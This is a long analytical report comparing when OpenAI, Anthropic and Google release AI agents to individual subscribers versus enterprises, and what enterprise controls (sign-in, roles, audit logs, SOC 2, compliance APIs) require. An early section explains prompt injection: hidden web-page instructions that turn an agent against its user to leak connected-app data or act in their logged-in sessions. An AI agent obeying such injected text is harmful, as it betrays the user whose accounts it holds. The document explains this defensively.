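# Why AI agents reach individual subscribers before companies with security teams

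## What is an AI agent, and what does a security team do about one?

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released dots, AI assistants that keep working after the user closes the app. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone. The dot then does the job on its own cloud computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the rollout began with adults on Pro, a plan for individuals, and Business Premium, a plan suited to small companies. Large organizations on ChatGPT Enterprise could use dots only as a beta, which stayed off until an administrator turned it on.

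That arrangement lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI turned dots on by default for Enterprise on 18 November. On 2 December, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed the new default, and OpenAI extended dots to Plus, its $20-a-month plan.

AI developers often release AI agents to individual subscribers first, and to large organizations later or with the feature switched off. Does this order move risk onto the people least able to manage it?

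### From chatbot to agent

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions for a user, such as clicking buttons, sending messages, making purchases or editing files. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it.

One of OpenAI's examples for dots shows what the extra step requires. A television that the user bought a few weeks ago drops in price by $300. The dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts to find a record of the purchase, such as a receipt in their email. It also has to read web pages that somebody else wrote and send a request in the user's name.

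This access has grown. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, users could link apps such as Gmail, and they signed in to other websites themselves by briefly taking over the agent's browser (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Dots can sign in through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In the United States, subscribers can also approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026).

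Reading, access and action each carry fairly little risk alone. If software reads strangers' web pages but can't access or change anything else, the worst it can do is mislead its user. A stranger has no way to give instructions to software that holds a password but never reads strangers' text. When the three are combined, text from a stranger can reach a program that acts with the user's authority.

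The resulting attack, called prompt injection, uses instructions hidden in content an agent reads to turn it against its user's wishes. The attacker only has to leave text where the agent will come across it, without stealing a password or breaking into the account. OpenAI gave the example of a web page with instructions in its invisible parts, which could lead an agent to hand over private data from a connected app or do something harmful on a site where the user is logged in. The company acknowledged that successful attacks on an agent "can have greater impact" than attacks on a system that only writes.

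An agent that runs unattended also has nobody watching it. The 2025 product showed a running account of its work on screen and required active supervision for certain tasks, such as sending email. A dot may be working while its owner sleeps. Instead of relying on supervision, OpenAI has dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, according to Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). Users can add Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). These safeguards matter for ordinary mistakes too, because an agent that misreads a request has the same permissions as one under attack.

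### Consumer, small-team and enterprise plans

A consumer plan is a free or paid account that one person opens and manages alone. Anthropic's Claude Pro and Max are consumer plans, and so are Google AI Pro and Ultra. OpenAI's consumer plans are Free, Go, Plus and three versions of Pro, which cost $100, $200 and $500 a month.

The word "consumer" therefore covers people with little in common except that they have no administrator. Since 2 October 2026, a Free user in the United States has been able to connect financial accounts to ChatGPT and ask it about spending and investments. A freelance programmer on the $500-a-month plan is paying partly for the fastest service in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and may know more about security than most office workers.

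Until 2 December, a dot on a personal account required Pro, which cost at least $100 a month. It would be odd to describe the early buyers, as a group, as the people least able to look after themselves, although paying that much doesn't show skill. The description fits better now that Plus subscribers have dots too.

A small-team plan is a self-serve plan for several people with few central controls. The main examples are ChatGPT Business (formerly Team) and Claude Team. The owner of a Business workspace can change fewer workspace-wide settings than an Enterprise owner can, according to OpenAI's *Feature controls and integrations with your tools*. Defaults can also differ. When OpenAI brought Sites, a tool for building and hosting small web apps, to Business in June 2026, it was on from the start, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). Eligible Enterprise workspaces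 got an "admin preview" in October, which let administrators review who may create and share sites before enabling the tool for members, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). A ten-person firm on a small-team plan may have nobody assigned to read either set of release notes.

An enterprise plan gives an organization central controls, logging and business data terms. ChatGPT Enterprise is one example, and OpenAI sells similar plans to universities and healthcare providers. Employees on an enterprise plan have managed accounts, whose features, permissions and records are controlled by the organization's administrators.

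A security team's controls apply to the workspace rather than the person. OpenAI lets one login hold separate personal and work ChatGPT workspaces. Where an employer permits both, an employee can switch within a minute, on the same laptop, from the workspace the security team manages to one it doesn't.

### What a security team does

A security team reviews the supplier before any employee sees the feature. It asks what data the product takes in, where the data goes, which subcontractors handle it, and whether an independent auditor has examined the supplier's controls, usually in a SOC 2 report. Dots show why subcontractors matter. In late October OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States exchange text messages with their dots, and those messages pass through an outside company, Linq. OpenAI says it tested the arrangement extensively with its own models and with outside security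 firms. A large corporate buyer can ask for the results before it signs up, but a Pro subscriber has to rely on OpenAI's statement.

Admin controls are the settings by which an organization decides who may use a feature, on which sites and data, and with what approval. In OpenAI's setup guide for new Enterprise workspaces, an organization first decides who runs the workspace and connects its own sign-in system. It then sorts employees into groups and gives the groups roles, each with its own permissions. Dots have a single permission, "Use dots", which administrators can grant to everyone or only to chosen roles. But one role that grants dots can give a member access even if another role turns it off, as the technology blog Digital Matters pointed out in *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026).

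Then the team restricts what the agent can reach. Administrators choose which apps employees may connect and whether an agent may change things in those apps or only read them. Since October, they have been able to set each plugin (an add-on that can link ChatGPT to another service) to available, installed or disabled for each role. For groups that need tighter limits, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which restricts web search, browsing and related functions and so leaves fewer ways for hostile text to reach the agent.

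Some restrictions are already in place before the security team changes any settings. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that tasks that start automatically in response to an event are off by default on ChatGPT Enterprise. This default seems sensible because an outsider may be able to cause the event, for instance by sending an email.

Once people are using the feature, the team needs an audit log, which is a record of who did what and when that the organization can inspect. OpenAI supplies this data to Enterprise customers, who can feed it into the monitoring software they already run. Employees can use a PIN to hide a chat from their own history, but its messages stay in the organization's logs.

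Watching for incidents is a separate job from keeping logs, and the supplier's checklist does not cover it. The monitoring step in OpenAI's guide is mostly about adoption, usage and cost. If an agent starts forwarding documents at three in the morning, the organization's chance of noticing depends on whether somebody has connected the logs to an alerting system and whether somebody responds to the alert.

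Last, the team removes access. It can link ChatGPT to the staff directory so that changes there carry over to people's accounts. It can also cut off an outside application for the whole organization from one page. OpenAI advises administrators to regularly recheck roles, connected apps and the actions those apps allow, because new features keep arriving.

Many organizations will do only part of this. OpenAI's guide says that not every organization needs every control. Eligible companies whose administrators missed the notices in November got dots by default.

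A person at home has the same jobs to fill.

| Job | Who does it for a person at home |
|---|---|
| Review the supplier | The subscriber, from launch posts and press coverage |
| Limit who may use the agent | The subscriber, who decides whether to create one and writes its rules |
| Restrict sites and connected apps | The subscriber, by connecting few apps and disconnecting idle ones |
| Keep logs | The developer, which shows the subscriber part of the record |
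| Watch for incidents | The developer's monitoring, plus whatever the subscriber happens to notice |
| Revoke access | The subscriber, by disconnecting apps and logging the agent out of websites |

The subscriber has to do four of the six jobs, and OpenAI has been fairly open about that. In 2025 it told users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent, and to disable connections they did not need for the task. It also gave them a one-click control that deletes the agent's browsing data and logs it out of every site.

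The logging available to users is weaker than its row in the table suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a security history, which shows a user recent sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings, with times and devices. This helps a user find out whether a stranger got into the account. But in a prompt injection, the agent acts within a session that the user opened, so the list of sign-ins would look normal.

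### First release, general availability and switching on

A feature has at least three release dates, and people arguing about who gets agents first often confuse them. The first is the first day any customer can use the feature, often as a research preview, which is labelled unfinished and often limited to certain plans. The second is general availability, when the supplier calls the feature finished and fully supports it. The third is the day an organization's administrators choose to turn it on, which varies between organizations.

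Workspace agents, which teams share, reached organizations first, moving from preview to general availability in the usual order. OpenAI announced them on 22 April 2026, and Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous workspace agents in ChatGPT* described them as a research preview for Business, Enterprise and education plans. A later note on OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) marks them as generally available. Neither source lists a consumer plan.

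Dots are a less clear case. By early November OpenAI's help pages described them as generally available to eligible Enterprise workspaces, but until 18 November they were off unless an administrator enabled them. The two weeks from 4 November were another admin preview, which gave administrators time to choose their settings before the default changed. OpenAI had also given two weeks' notice for its Microsoft Word add-in, which it announced on 17 September and set to turn on by default on 1 October.

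The change to the default did not create any dots, because each member has to create one. Digital Matters reported in *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) that OpenAI moved the billing date from 18 November to 14 January 2027 without moving the date of the default change.

So one company could have had dots at work under the September beta while another, which opted out, still has none in December. The delay from the Pro launch to the second company's eventual start would be months long, but the company would have chosen most of it. The supplier controls the gap between first release on a consumer plan and first release on an enterprise plan. For dots that gap was zero days, because OpenAI announced the Enterprise beta together with the Pro launch. The difference between Pro and Enterprise customers was the default setting.

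## Do individual subscribers really get agents first?

The launch of dots isn't enough to show whether individual subscribers get agents first, because the only difference between Pro subscribers and Enterprise customers was the default setting. Other launches are clearer, but some reached individuals first and others reached companies first. A fair answer requires a count of launches and a rule for which ones to include.

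### Which launches count

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish release notes that give the dates of new features and usually the plans that got them. This section uses OpenAI's general notes for ChatGPT, its notes for Enterprise customers and *ChatGPT agent* (2025); Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025); and Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Google's records end in July 2026, OpenAI's in late October and Anthropic's on 12 November.

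A launch counts if it is dated January 2025 or later and the developer said who could use it. It must also have introduced a new agent, or let an existing one act somewhere new, such as on the user's own screen, or run in a new way while the user is away. New models, extra connectors and office add-ins don't count. Features also don't count if they only read, remind or summarize, or if the user makes the final choice, as with restaurant bookings in ChatGPT.

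Coding tools are also excluded, because most of them serve programmers rather than the public. Excluding them makes the consumer-first pattern look stronger, since they would mostly add same-day launches. OpenAI released its Codex app for Mac to individuals and Enterprise customers on the same day, 2 February 2026, and did the same with the Windows version on 4 March. On 14 May, both groups got the ability to steer Codex from a phone, though it was switched off for Enterprise customers. Codex's control of Windows programs was a partial exception. Individuals got it on 29 May, while OpenAI told Enterprise customers to ask their account representative for early access. A wider Enterprise release followed on 11 June.

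Two well-known OpenAI products have no launch entry in these notes. Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser, went to Pro subscribers in the United States in January 2025, so it would have been another consumer-first case. Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, launched that October. It would have been a same-day case, since Enterprise administrators could turn on a beta from the start. OpenAI built Operator's core functions into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 instead of keeping it as a separate product, and it scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026.

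Microsoft is the largest omission. It sells much of its AI to organizations, so counting its launches would probably raise the number that reached organizations first.

### Sixteen launches

In the table, "open" means the developer had listed no enterprise release by the end of its notes. The number beside it is how many days had passed by then.

| Feature | First plan and date | Enterprise date | Release lag | Enterprise default |
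|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent: browses, fills in forms, edits spreadsheets | Plus, Pro and Team, 17 July 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 22 days | Not given |
| Claude in Chrome: clicks and navigates in the user's browser | Max, 26 August 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 114 days | Not given |
| Claude Cowork: works on files on the user's computer | Max, 12 January 2026 | By 12 February 2026 | 31 days at most | Not given |
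| Cowork run from a phone | Max, 17 March 2026 | None listed | Open, 240 days | – |
| Claude computer use: points and clicks on the user's screen | Pro and Max, 23 March 2026 | None listed | Open, 234 days | – |
| ChatGPT workspace agents: shared agents for routine team work | Business and Enterprise, 22 April 2026 | 22 April 2026 | Organizations only | Off |
| Gemini Spark: works across email, calendar and documents | Google AI subscribers, 19 May 2026 | None listed | Open, 59 days | – |
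| Claude Tag: takes on tasks in Slack conversations | Team and Enterprise, 23 June 2026 | 23 June 2026 | Organizations only | Not given |
| Cowork in the cloud: keeps working with the laptop closed | Max, 7 July 2026 | None listed | Open, 128 days | – |
| ChatGPT Work: handles long tasks across apps and files | Pro and Enterprise, 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 days | Off for two weeks, then on |
| Signed-in browsing in ChatGPT Work | Plus and Pro, 25 August 2026 | None listed | Open, 62 days | – |
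| Event-triggered tasks in ChatGPT Work | Plus, Pro and Enterprise, 25 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 0 days | Off |
| Dots: always-on agents with their own cloud computer | Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise, 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 0 days | Off until 18 November |
| ChatGPT team tasks: recurring jobs that colleagues share | Enterprise, 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Organizations only | Needs an administrator's setup |
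| Claude Duet: a proactive agent in its own app | Pro and Max, 21 October 2026 | None listed | Open, 22 days | – |
| Claude Meetings: joins a video call and makes documents during it | Team and Enterprise, 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | Organizations only | Not given |

Nine of the sixteen launches, a small majority, reached individuals before Enterprise customers. Three reached both on the same day, and four went only to organizations.

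The pattern also depends heavily on Anthropic. Eight of the launches are Anthropic's, and Pro or Max subscribers got access first in six of them. Seven are OpenAI's, and individuals got access first in only two: ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and signed-in browsing in August 2026. In 2026, OpenAI more often offered a new agent to Enterprise customers on the first day, but with the agent turned off.

Some products appear in the table more than once, which could skew the count. Four of the rows, for example, are Cowork or additions to it. In all, six launches added something to an existing product. Without those, ten launches remain, and individuals got access first in five of them.

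The additions are still worth keeping, because each one gives an agent more reach and again raises the question of who gets it first. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork, for example, ran on the user's Mac, inside a virtual machine (a sealed-off computer simulated in software), with access to local files. In March 2026 individuals became able to give it jobs from a phone, and six days later they could let Claude open files, point and click on their screen while they were out. On 9 April Anthropic declared Cowork generally available and gave Enterprise administrators a way to turn it on for some teams and off for others. Even with those controls available, Anthropic again began with Max in July when it let Cowork run in the cloud with no device online, and promised "more plans to follow".

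Claude in Chrome has the most detailed record of any launch in the table. The extension went to 1,000 Max subscribers on 26 August 2025, to 10,000 on 16 September, to everyone left on the Max waiting list on 29 September and to all Max subscribers on 24 November. From that date, subscribers could also schedule browser tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude finish it without asking again. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise plans got the extension 24 days later, together with controls that let administrators block it or limit the sites it could visit. Until then, individuals could run scheduled tasks with an extension that no organization could manage.

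### How long organizations wait

Only three of the nine consumer-first launches have an enterprise date, and Cowork's is approximate. Anthropic's notes have no entry for when Cowork reached organizations. But on 12 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that companies could now buy Enterprise plans on its website, it said each seat included Cowork. Organizations therefore waited at most 31 days after the consumer launch. The wait was 22 days for ChatGPT agent and 114 for Claude in Chrome, so the median of the three is between 22 and 31 days.

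This figure leaves out six launches with no listed enterprise date, and those may well be the slowest. If Enterprise customers still had no access to any of the six when each developer's notes ended, the median for all nine launches would be at least 62 days. But a missing entry doesn't prove that Enterprise customers lacked access, because Cowork reached them without an entry of its own. Phone control and computer use may have done the same. The evidence on Spark is weaker still, since Google doesn't say in its log whether people with company accounts on Google Workspace can use it.

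A typical wait of between three weeks and a few months fits these records. They don't support anything more exact.

Organizations also wait for features that carry much less risk than agents. ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions, reached Enterprise customers 16 days after individuals in the summer of 2025. In 2026, the wait was 80 days for a library that stores uploaded files (23 March to 11 June) and 15 days for a new voice model in July. The 22-day wait for ChatGPT agent falls within this range, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI was treating the agent as especially unready for companies.

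Anthropic, by contrast, released its memory feature, which lets Claude recall past chats, to company plans first. Team plans got it on 11 September 2025, Enterprise plans a week later, and Max subscribers on 23 October. During the same weeks, Anthropic was offering its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, only to Max subscribers. These examples suggest that Anthropic chose a different order for its browser agent, whereas OpenAI may have followed its usual one, though a full count of ordinary features might change the picture.

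### Which individuals come first

The individual subscribers who get agents on launch day are usually on a paid plan, and often an expensive one. No free plan was among the first to get any of the agents in the table. Four of the nine consumer-first launches began with Max, Anthropic's more expensive alternative to Pro.

The wait for cheaper plans varies widely. Cowork moved from Max to Pro in four days, and phone control was due to make the same move in two. Computer use, signed-in browsing and Duet had no Max-to-Pro step. Claude in Chrome reached Pro subscribers on 18 December 2025, the same day as Enterprise customers, so Pro subscribers did not get it first.

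Google and OpenAI have made cheaper plans wait for about two months. Spark reached Google AI Pro subscribers in the United States on 16 July 2026, 58 days after the start of Google's log. Until then, US users had needed a more expensive plan. Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* listed Pro at $20 a month and Ultra at $100 to $200, and noted that free users still had no access. OpenAI's Dots reached Plus subscribers 64 days after Pro subscribers.

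Some organizations were offered ChatGPT Work before ordinary subscribers. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI began rolling it out on web and mobile to Pro and Enterprise users, and said Plus and Business users would follow "over the coming days". A large company whose administrator turned Work on immediately could have had it before a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month.

So the early buyers of dots were typical, because most of the first users of a new agent pay a lot for AI. Subscribers on cheaper plans usually get the agent within about two months, and several of these agents reached them before any listed enterprise release.

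### Small teams

The table measures each lag up to the enterprise release, but small-team plans such as Team and Business could also count as plans for organizations. Counting them would change the lag for only one launch, ChatGPT agent. It reached Team on the same day as Plus and Pro, so its lag would fall from 22 days to zero.

Individuals then come first in eight of the sixteen launches, while four are same-day and four are for organizations only. The median wait doesn't shrink, and on the literal reading of the notes it rises to at least 88 days, because one of the shortest waits is no longer in the consumer-first group. The general result therefore doesn't depend much on how one classifies small teams.

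The choice of supplier matters more for a small firm. OpenAI tends to give its small-team plan new agents at the same time as its consumer plans. Team got ChatGPT agent alongside Plus and Pro, Business Premium got dots alongside Pro, and neither Business nor Plus had ChatGPT Work at first. Anthropic tends to treat Team like Enterprise, as it did for Claude in Chrome, Claude Tag and Claude Meetings. An office on ChatGPT Business is likely to get a new agent at about the time its staff could get it at home, while one on Claude Team is likely to wait as long as large companies do.

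### Europe

Developers sometimes leave European subscribers out of a launch. When OpenAI launched dots, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It didn't mention a similar exclusion for the Enterprise beta. If that wording is exact, a company in Paris could try dots in September 2026, but a Pro subscriber there could not.

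A clearer precedent dates from June 2025, when OpenAI had just let ChatGPT's research tool draw on connected services such as Gmail and SharePoint. Team, Enterprise and education customers could use those connections worldwide, but Plus and Pro subscribers could use them only outside the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For European users, OpenAI had put organizations ahead of individuals. The table omits these connections because they only supply information to a research tool, which doesn't make it an agent.

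When Google widened access to Spark on 17 June 2026, it left out the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as well as Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Nigeria and South Korea. Four weeks later it opened Spark to Ultra subscribers in all of those places except Nigeria and the three in Europe.

Among OpenAI's coding tools, the same European exclusions applied at launch to Codex's control of Windows programs and to a Mac feature that learns a task from one demonstration by the user. But Computer History, which records what a user does in chosen Mac apps so that ChatGPT can refer to it later, opened to European Pro users after only a week.

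But only two of the sixteen launches, Spark and dots, have a regional exclusion on record. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work in every region it supports, and Anthropic listed no regional exclusions for any of its eight launches.

### One person's agent or a team's

The order is fairly predictable from what an agent works with. The four launches limited to organizations were all for agents that a group shares. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a workspace agent can use a shared connection to an app, so colleagues don't each have to sign in. Claude Tag takes instructions in the Slack conversations where a team already works. With a team task, colleagues can review the results and edit the instructions, so the job doesn't depend on one employee. Claude Meetings appears in the call, where every participant can see it.

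The other twelve act through one person's browser, computer or accounts. They include all nine consumer-first launches and the three same-day launches.

The split seems to be partly a matter of definition. A subscriber at home has no colleagues to share a workspace agent with, so the absence of such agents from consumer plans is weak evidence of how developers treat individuals. If we set aside the four shared agents for this reason, individuals came first in nine of the remaining twelve launches.

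Meeting tools are a partial test, because one person could use them as easily as a team. Claude Meetings went to organizations. OpenAI's Meetings plugin went to Pro and Business on 29 September 2026, with Enterprise "coming soon". It takes notes for one user and keeps them private unless that user shares them. (It isn't in the table because it only takes notes.) The two tools do similar work, and the one built for a single user reached individuals first. But they come from different companies, so the difference may have another cause.

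Two additions that OpenAI made to ChatGPT Work on 25 August 2026 offer a better comparison. One was event-triggered tasks, which OpenAI made available to Enterprise customers immediately. The feature was off by default and worked only with apps that their administrators had approved, such as Gmail or Slack.

The other addition let ChatGPT Work use websites that require a login. The user types a password into the site's own login screen, where the model can't see it, and the session may stay open for later tasks. OpenAI suggested using the feature to book an appointment at a motor-vehicle office, fill out passport forms or check the cost of an X-ray through an insurer's site. ChatGPT Work asks for confirmation before consequential steps such as a payment. OpenAI released signed-in browsing only to Plus and Pro, and two months later its Enterprise notes still had no entry for it.

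The same company added both features to the same agent, so differences between companies or agents can't explain the order. The features did differ in the kind of access they gave. An administrator can approve Gmail or Slack once for a whole company, but signed-in browsing can reach many sites where one person has an account, and a company would need other ways to control it. The suggested uses are also mostly personal errands, so weaker demand from employers could be part of the reason.

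Some agents are further from the consumer market than any in the table. In July 2026 OpenAI released Presence, a platform for running voice or chat agents that handle high-volume work, to companies in a limited general release. OpenAI's own telephone support runs on it. People reach these agents by contacting a company rather than by subscribing, so there is no consumer release to compare.

OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work, event-triggered tasks and dots to Enterprise customers on the same day as individual subscribers, but employees could use them only if an administrator turned them on. Where no administrator did, eligible employees waited two weeks for Work and 50 days for dots, and event-triggered tasks stayed off. If we count an agent as available only when it works without anyone in the organization having to turn it on, individuals came first in all twelve launches of one-person agents.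 In these three, an administrator could have removed the wait on the first day by changing a setting, but in the other nine the company had to wait for the developer.

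## What does a company need before it can switch an agent on?

An enterprise release lets a company enable an agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will work with the company's sign-in system, keep the records its lawyers need or be covered by its existing contracts. Most of these requirements long predate agents and apply to any software that handles the company's data. Meeting them is slow partly because developers often have to repeat the work for each new product.

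### Sign-in, roles and websites

Single sign-on lets employees log in to all their work applications through one system that the employer runs. The employer can require a second proof of identity everywhere, and when somebody leaves, closing one account locks them out of everything. Many companies add automatic provisioning, which creates and removes accounts in each application as the staff directory changes. An agent built into an existing product can often use that product's connections to these systems, but a separate program, such as a new browser, may need its own.

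Role-based access determines which employees get which features. Anthropic added it in stages in 2026, letting Enterprise administrators limit Cowork to chosen groups from 9 April, connectors and their tools from 28 May, and models from 1 July. By September a role could control 19 capabilities, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells software for monitoring employees' use of AI. Harmonic also warned that a role set to "All capabilities" automatically gains each new capability Anthropic releases, so an administrator who chose that setting may have approved an agent before it was released.

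A company will also want to decide which sites an agent that browses the web can visit. An allowlist limits the agent to the sites it names, while a blocklist names sites the agent may not use. On 4 September 2025, 27 days after ChatGPT agent reached Enterprise, OpenAI announced that workspace owners could have sites blocked by contacting their account manager. A year later, OpenAI let administrators of its desktop software set detailed rules for websites themselves, restrict uploads and downloads, and choose which Mac and Windows programs an agent could operate.

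These lists don't always cover every route to the web. For example, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, a company's network limits for Cowork don't apply to web search, which owners have to turn off separately.

### Logs, legal searches and data location

A large company usually collects logs from all its systems in one monitoring tool, called a SIEM (security information and event management). The tool can then connect an odd sign-in with an odd file transfer an hour later. For this to work with an agent, the supplier has to log the agent's actions and export the logs in a format the tool can read.

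Lawyers also need these records, because a company in a lawsuit or investigation may have to find and preserve every relevant document, a process called eDiscovery. Financial firms in the United States must also archive certain business records under rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. AI suppliers meet these needs with a compliance API, an interface that lets a company's own tools collect conversations and activity automatically. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists archiving services built for those financial rules, alongside dozens of security products. OpenAI's interface has been part of a wider logging platform since December 2025, with log files that nobody can alter, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024).

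Companies have to delete records as well as keep them. A retention policy sets how long a company keeps each kind of data, and the supplier has to apply that policy to whatever the agent creates. Some customers want the supplier to keep none of their content, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't support zero data retention for Cowork or Claude in Chrome.

Data residency means keeping data in a particular country or region. Suppliers tend to add it one region and one feature at a time. In October 2026, OpenAI's Sites tool could store new sites in the United States or the EU for customers who required it, but customers with data residency in other regions could not keep their sites there.

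Encryption can cause a similar delay. Some companies hold their own encryption keys so that they can cut off the supplier's access to their data. When OpenAI launched workspace agents on 22 April 2026, it excluded these companies until 7 May, so they waited 15 days longer than other organizations. The example doesn't show a delay relative to consumers, because OpenAI never offered them workspace agents.

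### SOC 2 and the observation period

SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type I report, an auditor judges whether a supplier's security controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked throughout an observation period, usually of several months. The auditor might check whether a sample of former employees lost access on time, or whether somebody reviewed each change in a sample of software changes. Corporate buyers generally prefer Type II because it includes evidence of how the controls worked in practice.

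A new product has no such evidence on its first day. Even after it has run for long enough, customers have to wait for the period to end and for the auditor to write the report. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, one of the company's Type II reports covered January to June 2025. OpenAI then changed from six-month to 12-month periods, and its next report covered July 2025 to June 2026. The reports cover consecutive periods, but customers had no test results from after June 2025 until the second half of 2026.

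The change made the evidence stronger but the wait for it longer. If OpenAI had added a new product to its audit on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent, the observation period would have ended 167 days later under the old schedule and 348 days later under the new one.

A product can be within the scope of an audit before an auditor has tested it for a full period, because new products often share servers, staff procedures and security software with older ones. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) counts a product as in scope when it is "covered by the controls assessed under that framework". For enterprise products, the page lists SOC 2 Type II and two international standards, ISO 27001 for managing information security and ISO 27701 for managing privacy. OpenAI Presence, the platform for customer-service agents, was in scope for two of these three frameworks on 28 July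 2026, six days after its limited general release. OpenAI had already used Presence experimentally in its own phone support, which may have helped.

A SOC 2 report sets out what the auditor examined, so it is stronger evidence than a tick on a list of products. Neither measures how easily a hostile web page can take over an agent. SOC 2 covers matters such as who at the supplier can reach customers' data, so an agent could be in scope and still be easy to hijack.

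### Health data

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health records, requires a hospital or insurer to sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patients' information for it. The agreement makes the supplier legally responsible for protecting that information. It may not cover every feature of a product, even one sold for healthcare. When OpenAI added event-triggered tasks to ChatGPT for Healthcare in August 2026, it left them outside the agreement and told customers not to use them with patients' information.

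### Atlas

OpenAI's Atlas browser met few of these requirements. *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, a help page for administrators, names only two protections for business customers: OpenAI didn't train its models on their content, and users could clear their own browsing data and change their privacy settings. The page also lists eleven areas that were not yet covered, seven of which match common company requirements.

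| Requirement | What Atlas lacked |
|---|---|
| Sign-in | Its own enforcement of single sign-on, and automatic provisioning |
| Roles and websites | Its own roles, allowlists and blocklists |
| Logs and legal search | Compliance API records, and links to SIEM and eDiscovery tools |
| Retention | Assured coverage of browsing data, browser memories and agent activity |
| Data residency | Storage in a chosen region |
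| Independent audit | A place in the scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO audits |
| Software updates | An enterprise update channel, or a way to stay on one version |

The other four were accessibility, network controls, management of browser extensions and the subcontractors that Atlas might use for search.

OpenAI told companies not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data. That excluded much of what employees do in a browser. An employee who used Atlas to look up a phone number in the customer database would have broken the rule. OpenAI suggested a small pilot with harmless test data and no real passwords for company systems.

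The same warning applied to Business and Enterprise customers. Atlas was off for Enterprise until an administrator enabled it, but it was available to every Business workspace by default. A small accounting firm on Business could therefore install Atlas straight away, and would have had to read the help page to learn that OpenAI advised against using it for clients' accounts.

OpenAI listed Atlas as having no single sign-on enforcement or roles of its own, but further down the same page it told administrators that their existing sign-in settings applied to Atlas and that roles could control who used it. OpenAI probably added these controls and forgot to correct the list.

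OpenAI had still not closed the larger gaps in late July 2026, less than two weeks before it withdrew Atlas. It listed the audits, compliance logs and data residency as missing. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, which run from the October 2025 launch to March 2026, record tab groups, saved prompts and support for several ChatGPT accounts, but no compliance coverage. Atlas is also absent from the July list of products in audit scope.

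The observation period doesn't fully explain this. Atlas was on the market for more than eight months of the audit year that ended in June 2026, which would have given an auditor plenty to test. OpenAI may have decided not to invest in certifying a product it was about to replace. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed administrators to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension instead. ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex are in SOC 2 scope, so companies may get better coverage from these replacements, but they would need the audit report to confirm that the scope includes the new browser functions.

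### Cowork

Anthropic's Cowork had similar gaps in early 2026, but Anthropic turned it on by default for organizations. An early version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes Cowork as it was in late March, during the research preview. One switch turned Cowork on or off for everyone in an organization, and a company that wanted it for a single team had to ask Anthropic. Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs, the compliance API or data exports. Conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't manage or export them.

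Anthropic advised companies that needed audit trails not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Since Cowork was already on, these companies had to notice the advice and turn Cowork off, or rely on employees to keep regulated work out of it.

As a partial substitute, Cowork could send companies data on usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the April general release added more detail, including which files Cowork read or changed and whether a person had approved each action. A security team could feed these events into its SIEM and set up alerts, but Anthropic warned that the events didn't replace audit logging for compliance.

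The same release did not add Cowork to the compliance API, which Anthropic had introduced in August 2025, before Cowork existed. When Anthropic announced Cowork's general availability, companies that had to keep full records still couldn't collect them through the usual interface.

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* is undated, but other evidence places it between 7 July 2026, when Anthropic began releasing the web and phone versions of Cowork that it covers, and 11 August, when it was already online. Coverage started as a beta for Enterprise customers, and Harmonic dates its general availability to 26 August. With this coverage, a company's tools could collect one transcript per session, containing the prompts, the responses, the agent's tool use and a verified user identity.

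| What a company might need | When Cowork had it | Days after the Max launch |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Cowork | By 12 February 2026 | 31 at most |
| Control over which teams use it | 9 April | 87 |
| Full session records, in beta | Between 7 July and 11 August | 176 to 211 |
| A health-data agreement | Between 14 September and late November | 245 to about 320 |
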